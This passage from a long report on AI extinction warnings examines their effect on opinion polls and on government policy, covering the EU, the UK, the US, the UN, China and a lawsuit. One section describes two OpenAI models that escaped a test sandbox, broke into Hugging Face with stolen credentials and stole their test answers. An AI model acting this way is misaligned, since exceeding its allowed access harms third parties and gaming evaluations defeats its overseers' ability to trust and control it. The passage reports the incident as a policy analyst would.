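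Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the rise in the median answer from 50% to 70% was a move of only one range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

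Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers may have been learning something the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weaknesses in the argument.

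Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and he was evaluating his own talk. The study has no control group. The audience was also unusual, since they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people completed the survey before the talk but could not be matched to a survey completed afterwards. If some of them left because they disliked what they heard, the remaining answers would exaggerate the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, and also that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

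Most of the audience (93%) already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, so overall agreement could not rise much. It reached 96%, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

### Liking a message, believing it and acting on it

The message test and the studies of the Doomsday packet and the Harvard talk measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Extinction seems to be a bad subject for campaigners in the message test but an effective one in the other two studies.

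Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people preferred. Someone can find a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction and still become more worried after seeing the second. The Doomsday and Harvard studies measured beliefs minutes after people had read or heard a long argument. None of the three studies measured what people did. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest by asking what would move people to act, but such answers can be a poor guide to behavior, as with the Yale students who said they were keener on vaccination but didn't get vaccinated.

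A 2026 poll suggests that getting people to act on the risk from AI is harder than convincing them it exists. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, before the July attack. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a top issue.

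About 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. So people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a leading political issue.

Some respondents may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Others may believe it but see nothing they could do, and Witte's theory predicts that these people will turn their attention to other things. Either way, persuading more people that extinction is likely may create very little political pressure.

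Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. The statement seems to have made some people curious about extinction but not about regulation. Search figures are volatile, though, and people can support a law without searching for it.

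A petition website could measure action directly by showing each visitor one of several texts at random and counting how many readers of each text sign or go on to contact a legislator. Team Human would be well placed to try this.

### Similar fears, different questions

Polls cover far more people than experiments do, but their results depend heavily on the question. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the extinction statement on behalf of the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed with it. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. It's easy to agree that preventing something terrible should be a priority when the question doesn't mention what would have to be given up. The YouGov poll also can't show that the published statement had persuaded anyone, since many people might have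 agreed with the sentence without having heard of it before.

Polls in autumn 2026 measured fear more directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The combined 73% is nearly three times the share of voters who had called extinction likely in June. Some people may have changed their minds over the summer, but the wording alone could explain much of the gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can sensibly be concerned that AI "could potentially" cause it and still answer no when asked whether it is likely.

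News reports blurred these distinctions further. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear", while The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk". Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. All three reports may concern the same poll, but "terrified" is a much stronger description than seeing a "moderate risk".

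Questions about speed produced more consistent answers. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the network's September poll showed that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

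| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority? | 70% agree |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% say yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat |
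| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. Support for caution was strong even when a question mentioned a drawback. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. In the same survey, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

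When asked to choose, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves, which is closer to the danger described in the most apocalyptic letters.

### How far apart must two polls be?

The best way to tell whether opinion has changed is to compare answers to the same question at different times. Two polls will differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind, because each reaches a different random sample.

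Suppose that exactly half of the population holds an opinion, and that two polls each ask 1,000 people about it. The standard error of one poll, a measure of how far its result typically strays from the truth, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.6 percentage points. To get the standard error of the difference between the polls, add the two squared errors and take the square root:

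√(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

Chance alone produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors only about one time in twenty. For two polls of 1,000 people each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, which puts that threshold at about 4.4 points. Chance could plausibly explain any smaller difference.

Real polls need a somewhat larger gap, because pollsters weight some respondents more than others to match the population, which adds to the error. *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds* reports that Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 people had a margin of error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of that size. Two polls with margins of 3.3 would have to differ by about 4.7 points.

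Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April 2025 that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) put the figure at 55% in March 2026, and by late September it was 53%. The 11-point rise in the first year is far too large to be chance. The two-point fall over the next six months could easily be chance, even though those months included the July attack, the lab employees' statement, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown.

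The only clear rise in this series came before the loudest warnings. The flat result shows that the warnings did not noticeably worsen people's views of AI in their daily lives. But it is weak evidence about whether they made people more afraid for humanity, because the question is about day-to-day life. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

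Pessimism can also fade. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The figure was 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Whatever the warnings of 2023 did to public opinion, the effect on this measure did not last two years. (Gallup's percentages are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because people could also say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did in 2026.)

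### Party differences

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to be concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Figures for subgroups are less precise than those for whole samples, but chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among liberals. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance would rarely produce a change of more than 8 points.

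The partisan gap was also large in a poll YouGov conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Other polls show almost no gap between the parties. In July 2026, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Ortutay and Sanders likewise described concern about the speed of AI development as bipartisan. The most likely reason for the difference is that the questions used different thresholds for risk. Most people in both parties see at least some risk, so asking whether AI is "somewhat" risky shows little difference between them, whereas asking about "very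 serious" risks can reveal one. The Wisconsin survey also came before the September warnings, which may have widened the gap.

One possible cause of the gap is that people take cues from politicians they support. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, so conservatives who hear a warning from a lab employee also hear the president disagree. Liberals may have grown more worried because they don't trust his administration to control the technology. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

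### Warnings or incidents?

All of the September and October polls came after the July attack and the warnings that followed it. A person who told Quinnipiac in September that they feared for human survival could have been reacting to the attack, the warnings, job losses or a dispute about a nearby data centre.

Asking people what changed their minds would not do much to separate the effects of the warnings from those of the incidents, because each strengthened the other. Amodei's warning cited the July attack as a reason for slowing down. The attack made his warning more credible, and the warning gave journalists a reason to write about the attack again. Perhaps neither would have changed many minds alone, in which case the effect cannot be divided between them.

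Coxon posted his warning about seven weeks after news of the July attack, so daily polls asking the same question could have shown whether worry jumped just afterwards. This would have helped separate the effect of the September warnings from that of the attack, though not the effect of Coxon's posts from that of Amodei's essay, which came four days later. The difference between liberals and conservatives is another clue. Everyone lived through the same incidents, so if incidents alone drove opinion, conservatives should have become more worried too. But the two groups follow different news and may have heard different accounts of the attack.

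It also seems unlikely that people became worried just because they trusted the executives who warned them. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. If 73% fear for human survival and 74% distrust these leaders, at least 47% must do both. The distrust extended beyond that autumn and the United States. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey of five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

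Nearly half of Americans, then, share a fear with people they distrust. They may have got it from a film, a scientist or the news of the attack instead. Or the warnings may have caused some of the distrust. When an executive says a product could kill everyone and keeps building it, people have a reason both to believe the warning and to think less of the executive.

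## Have the letters changed what governments do?

Most of the letters ask governments to act, so new laws would be better evidence of success than new polls. Governments have done a good deal about AI since the spring of 2023. But much of it might have happened without any letters, because the products that alarmed the signatories also alarmed ministers. Four checks help to decide when a letter deserves some credit for a policy:

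1. *Order.* The letter appeared before officials decided on the policy.
2. *Citation.* Officials gave the letter or its signatories as a reason.
3. *Match.* The policy resembles what the signatories requested.
4. *Rival causes.* Nothing else explains the timing as well.

A government's citation of a letter doesn't establish that the letter influenced it. Ministers may quote a letter to lend authority to a decision they made months earlier, and may never mention one that did persuade them. A match between a letter's request and later policy proves little when the request is vague. Almost anything a government does about AI safety fits the 2023 statement's request to make extinction risk "a global priority". Other causes are the hardest to rule out, because people usually write open letters in response to news that governments have also heard.

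The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA does well on most of these checks. The international meeting that Berg and his colleagues wanted took place the next year, and the NIH guidelines followed. The letter was about a potential danger, so there was no accident that could explain these results instead.

A letter may put AI on the agenda of people in power, change the vocabulary they use, prompt them to found an institution, or lead them to pass binding rules. Only binding rules force companies to do anything, whereas a politician can change the agenda and the vocabulary with one speech.

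### Europe answers the pause letter

After the pause letter, no lab stopped training, and no government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had wanted as a fallback. The signatories did receive an official reply within three weeks, on 17 April 2023, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023).

The twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who signed the reply all had a formal role in negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, so the open letter had reached people who could act on it. They shared some of the original signatories' concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This is a generous summary of a letter whose main request was for labs to stop immediately. Fox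 News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech* reported that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the negotiations, called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

The twelve promised to add rules to the AI Act for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit. They wanted companies to be more open with regulators and asked non-democratic countries to show "restraint and responsibility", but they did not ask anyone to pause.

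Their reply came after the open letter and cited it, but the rules they promised are harder to attribute to the letter. The twelve wrote that the recent progress of AI, and the public's access to it, had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and they mentioned the letter only after that. European officials also already knew about the subject, since OpenAI had lobbied them about general-purpose models in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does contain binding duties for the developers of such models. The letter may have made those duties easier to defend, but ChatGPT's release explains their timing at least as well.

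### Two leaders quote the extinction statement

In the autumn of 2023, two of Europe's most powerful politicians read the extinction statement aloud, word for word, but their later proposals had much less to do with it.

In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement to the European Parliament on 13 September. She then proposed finishing the AI Act, opening Europe's supercomputers to start-ups so that they could train AI models, and creating an international panel of experts on AI. The panel would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. The AI Act predated the statement, and von der Leyen had promised before taking office in 2019 to start work on it. The supercomputer scheme would, if anything, speed AI up. Only the panel might owe something to the statement, though the signatories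 had not asked for one.

The British government's response was more substantial. On 24 May 2023, six days before the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) gives the purpose as joint action on safe and responsible AI. They discussed risks including "existential threats", according to LBC's *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears* (2023).

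On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentions that "dozens of leading experts" (in fact over 350) had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. But it also mentions the G7 meeting in Hiroshima in May, where leaders agreed to work together on AI, Sunak's talks with the three lab heads, and a £100 million British taskforce. Eight days is also very little time to conceive and announce an international summit, so the statement may have done more to help Sunak explain the summit than to cause it.

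The lab heads had warned Sunak privately before they warned the public, so even if their fears influenced him, the other signatures may have added little.

The best evidence that the signatures mattered is a speech Sunak gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that extinction was not something people should be "losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He justified acting anyway on the grounds that many of "the biggest developers of this technology" were giving the warning themselves, so leaders had a duty to take it seriously. He therefore found the identity of the signatories persuasive, or at least thought his audience would.

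Yet Sunak drew a cautious conclusion from it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He asked how anyone could write sensible laws about something they did not yet fully understand. The pause letter's signatories had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of understanding. The extinction statement contains no policy, so politicians were free to choose their own remedies. Von der Leyen's included supercomputer time for start-ups.

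### What became of the institute and the summit

According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute put the existing taskforce "on a permanent footing", so it was partly a new name for an old project. In June, ministers had described the taskforce as a way to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI". By October, Sunak was presenting the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided. The money's stated purpose had moved from adopting AI towards testing it. Of everything Sunak did, this shift best fits the warnings of that spring, although the private meetings might also explain it.

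The institute still exists as the AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* on 14 September 2026 that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside every lab.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union as participants. Including both the United States and China was an achievement. The participants agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they also worried about "unintended issues of control".

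Catastrophe and loss of control had therefore become subjects that governments could discuss in an official document, but the declaration does not mention extinction. The participants resolved to cooperate and to study the risks, "recognising our approaches may differ", and encouraged developers to be open about their safety plans. They did not promise to slow anything down or accept any legally binding rule. They agreed to meet again in 2024.

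France hosted the third of these meetings in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" that had been in the name of the first. Britain and the United States declined to sign the final statement.

### An American order and its revocation

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies to regulate, test and promote AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with a statement of purpose. The statement lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, but doesn't mention extinction or any open letter.

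The order does much better on the check for a match. The pause letter's signatories had asked for a system to track large concentrations of computing power, for audits, and for watermarks on AI-made content. Biden ordered work on labelling AI-made content, and told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report:

- their plans for training such models
- how they protected the trained models from theft
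- the results of safety tests, including any on biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself
- the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster

Until the department set its own thresholds, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster counted as large if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, so the government would know about any site that could train a model of that size that quickly.

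The pause letter's signatories wanted labs to stop at GPT-4. Biden instead wanted labs to notify the government when the computing power used to train a model passed a threshold, which was roughly five times what GPT-4 used, according to outside estimates.

The order's reporting duties applied to "dual-use" models, and its definition of these also covered a danger that the signatories feared. A model could qualify if it might escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", but the definition's other two examples concern weapons and cyberattacks.

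The match is good, but other causes could explain it. The order builds on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, two federal documents that predate the pause letter. Seven large technology companies had also agreed to voluntary rules on safety and security that summer, as von der Leyen noted in her speech. Most likely, the letter's drafters and Biden's advisers had taken their ideas from the same policy researchers.

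The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) explained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". California's legislators still used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations when they defined a frontier model later that year.

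### The breach of Hugging Face

By 2026 the letters had to compete with much more dramatic events. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research system that OpenAI had not released. Nolan describes what they did:

1. They escaped from the sandbox, a sealed computing environment in which OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability.
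2. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet.
3. They used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.
4. They stole the answers to the test they were taking.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

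*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by frontier-lab employees, came out about a week after the disclosure of the attack, so the attack could also explain almost everything officials did about AI that autumn. It gave them a crime with a named victim, whereas the employees warned of a danger in general terms. The effects of the attack and the statement are also hard to separate because the attack made people more willing to listen to the employees. But the statement was not just a reaction to the attack. In June, Anthropic had already called for the option of a slowdown, and the organisers seem to have collected most of the signatures before the launch.

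The attack came closer than any letter to triggering a lab's promise to pause. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. Nolan reported that several outside experts told Fortune the attack might have reached this level. OpenAI did not confirm this. It shut down and encrypted the research system, and said none of its planned releases were involved.

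### American policy before the employees' statement

Some American policies from 2026 that look like responses to the employees' statement came before it. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks before the statement. It invites companies to let the government examine powerful new models for 30 days before giving access to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. It also directs agencies to develop a secret test of models' hacking ability to determine which ones the review covers, and to set up a clearinghouse for information about AI-related weaknesses in software.

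The review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and that 30 days might be too short to find every risk. It also saw a shift in federal policy from AI safety (making models behave as people want) towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Given the order's focus on hacking, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April is more likely than any open letter to have influenced it. The announcement was also a warning, but about a particular product that officials could test.

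The administration went further that summer than its voluntary order suggested. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan. This was probably the closest any government had come to a compulsory pause, but it restricted access to finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. Officials were worried about hacking, not extinction, and they acted with few published rules. The administration imposed these restrictions even though it opposed most AI regulation, and its reasons had little to do with the pause letter.

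### A week at the United Nations

World leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly nine days after Amodei published his essay. On 21 September a group of them issued a statement that closely resembles an open letter. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The list covers 20 countries, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France.

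The leaders gave as reasons that AI systems had recently evaded safeguards during tests, exploited security flaws and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", which accurately describes the Hugging Face breach. They then mentioned warnings by "leading scientists and executives" that AI could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The statement therefore passes the check for citation, but it fails the check for rival causes because the leaders also cited the incidents themselves.

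Their requests match the summer's appeals fairly well. They called for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, which resembles Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. They also wanted countries to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The lab employees had asked for this kind of tool, though they wanted the American government to support it.

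The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a demand for binding safety measures. The leaders did ask for "mandatory" testing before release, but they asked companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors. Some signatories can, including von der Leyen and the leaders of eight EU countries, who were in the unusual position of asking others for rules they had the power to propose themselves.

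The next day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). This is the letters' clearest effect on vocabulary in either year. Few people had used "pacing" in this sense before the summer, and Guterres used it eight weeks after it appeared in a petition by lab employees. Amodei's essay probably helped spread the term. Guterres could have chosen a stronger word such as "pause" or "halt", so the employees' cautious choice may have mattered.

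On 23 September Amodei, Sam Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei told the council badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Two months before, models from Altman's company had broken into Hugging Face. That break-in would have been reason enough to hold the meeting even if nobody had ever signed an open letter.

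A UN-backed scientific panel had warned earlier that week that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the breach. Von der Leyen and Sunak had both proposed an expert panel on AI after quoting the extinction statement in 2023. The statement might deserve a little credit for the idea of such a panel, but three years of other advocacy came between their speeches and the panel's warning.

Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but also wanted every country to license AI systems before companies developed them, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on recursive self-improvement and bar firms that broke the rules from its market. The leaders had promised none of these measures. Three and a half years after organising the pause letter, the institute was still asking for most of what the letter had requested.

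### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump first responded to the September warnings by rejecting them. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reported that on 14 September he called himself the "Hoax Buster" on his Truth Social network and described the hoax as "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", with robots marching into cities. He compared such fears to warnings about climate change. He also described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and suggested that he was enough of a guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

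Trump chose the version of the warning that was easiest to mock, robots marching into cities, which none of the letters mentions. But by spending an evening denying that AI will destroy the world, he at least put the question on the agenda. A week later he told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so the employees' request for American support of such an effort failed for the time being.

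His tone then changed. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported.

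The new task force is an institution set up after the warnings, and its name includes the word campaigners favour most. But the president had many other reasons to sound more concerned that autumn. The Hugging Face breach had shown what uncontrolled agents could do, congressional elections were due in November, and two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. He may also have come to see control of AI mainly as a matter of national security, which would explain why he put an intelligence official in charge. He did not credit any letter in these remarks.

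Congress could have passed binding rules without waiting for the president to propose them. In July the Congressional Research Service had presented it with the basic choice between continuing to rely on voluntary cooperation and requiring companies to test certain models before release. According to White, federal policymakers still disagreed in mid-September about how to respond to the warnings. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill a month later, when Anthropic's rival draft leaked.

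### China

Chinese officials also began by dismissing the warnings. White reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American proposals to slow down "fearmongering", and that China had no plans to slow its own development. Yet at about the same time Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, said that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. He was worried about the Party's control of China rather than whether humans could control AI.

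An essay published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, was closer to the letters. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

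The essay's wording is a real change for a journal that Party officials read for guidance, but the essay does not set policy. Its remark about models escaping constraints sounds more like a response to incidents such as the July breach than to a petition by American lab employees. Chinese scientists had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the fear did not have to come from abroad. Amodei's plan depends on an eventual agreement with China, which the essay makes slightly easier to imagine.

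### From quotation to rule

| Episode | Did officials cite a letter or warning? | Strongest rival cause | Where it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Parliament members' reply, April 2023 | Yes, the pause letter | ChatGPT, and an AI Act already under negotiation | A promise of rules, which the AI Act later included; no pause |
| Von der Leyen's speech, September 2023 | Yes, the extinction statement | Her plans for the AI Act dated from 2019 | Vocabulary, and a proposal for a panel |
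| British summit and institute, 2023 | Yes, the extinction statement | Private talks with lab heads, and the G7 | A lasting institution that relies on voluntary testing |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Not in its statement of purpose | ChatGPT and earlier federal work | Binding duties to report, revoked in January 2025 |
| Leaders' call at the UN, September 2026 | Yes, "scientists and executives" | The Hugging Face breach | Agenda and vocabulary |
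| Trump's task force, October 2026 | Not in the remarks quoted here | The breach, elections and national security | An institution; opposition to robust regulation |

Most of the clearest citations of the letters are in non-binding policies. Biden's order, which did impose duties on companies, does not mention a letter in its statement of purpose. The AI Act is a partial exception, since some of its negotiators had responded to the pause letter, but they were already writing the law when it appeared. This is what one would expect if politicians risk little by quoting a warning about extinction but could lose votes and investment by regulating a powerful industry.

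The checks probably miss some influence. A letter might persuade a junior official who drafts a rule two years later and cites only technical reports. It might also make a proposal respectable enough for others to put forward. Historians with access to the drafts and emails behind these policies could look for such effects, but speeches and published orders do not reveal them.

### A lawsuit asks for the halt

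Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for legislators. On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits including Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

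In 2023 Sunak treated the developers' fears as a reason to set up an institute. The non-profit plaintiffs now treat such fears as evidence against the companies, arguing that a firm that believes its product might kill everyone should not keep building it. The columnist Cal Newport had made a similar argument about Anthropic, but the plaintiffs are making theirs to a judge, who can order a company to stop.

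A court order of this kind would come closer to the pause letter's request than any law or policy since 2015. The plaintiffs still have much to prove. An executive who says that AI in general could be catastrophic has not admitted that a particular model is dangerous, and a judge may think that legislators should make decisions about a whole industry. The companies can also point out that their leaders asked for regulation in many of the same speeches. Four of the five defendants also face the opposite claim, from subscribers who sued in September and accuse them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

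## Can dramatic warnings backfire?

The company leaders who warned about AI presumably did not expect anyone to use their words against them in court. Such warnings might also damage campaigners' credibility, speed up the race that campaigners want to slow, provoke rich opponents, or drive frightened people to despair or violence. Only the opponents' spending is well documented. The evidence for the other effects is mainly some private emails, one criminal case and plausible reasoning.

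### Crying wolf

Thirteen days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Marc Hyden compared the warnings about AI with two earlier prophecies in *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. One was the prediction, supposedly based on the Mayan calendar, that the world would end on 21 December 2012. For the other, Hyden wrote that the climate activist Greta Thunberg "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". Hyden wanted AI companies to regulate themselves rather than ignore safety.

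A list of doomsday predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would survive to record a success. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether this warning is true, though it is a fair reminder that people often predict the end of the world on poor evidence. The Thunberg example is different, because her 2018 tweet passed on a warning that humanity had five years to stop using fossil fuels, which is a deadline for action, not a date for the end of the world. Coxon's words could be misread too. Hyden quotes him as predicting that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already", and if 2028 begins quietly, few people will remember that he said "could".

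Six years earlier, the AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) had worried about this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They feared that if too many concerns about existential safety turned out to be unreasonable, people would come to see the whole subject as inflammatory. They called this a "cry wolf" effect but had not measured it. David Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that the warnings were no publicity stunt.

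Some evidence that warnings can backfire comes from weather forecasting. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. But people can tell when a tornado warning was false because it expires within hours, whereas a warning about superintelligence has no clear expiry date.

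### How much trust should a quiet year cost?

Suppose someone warns that there is a 10% chance of disaster every year, and a listener thinks this is as likely to be right as the view that there is no risk. Then five years pass without a disaster.

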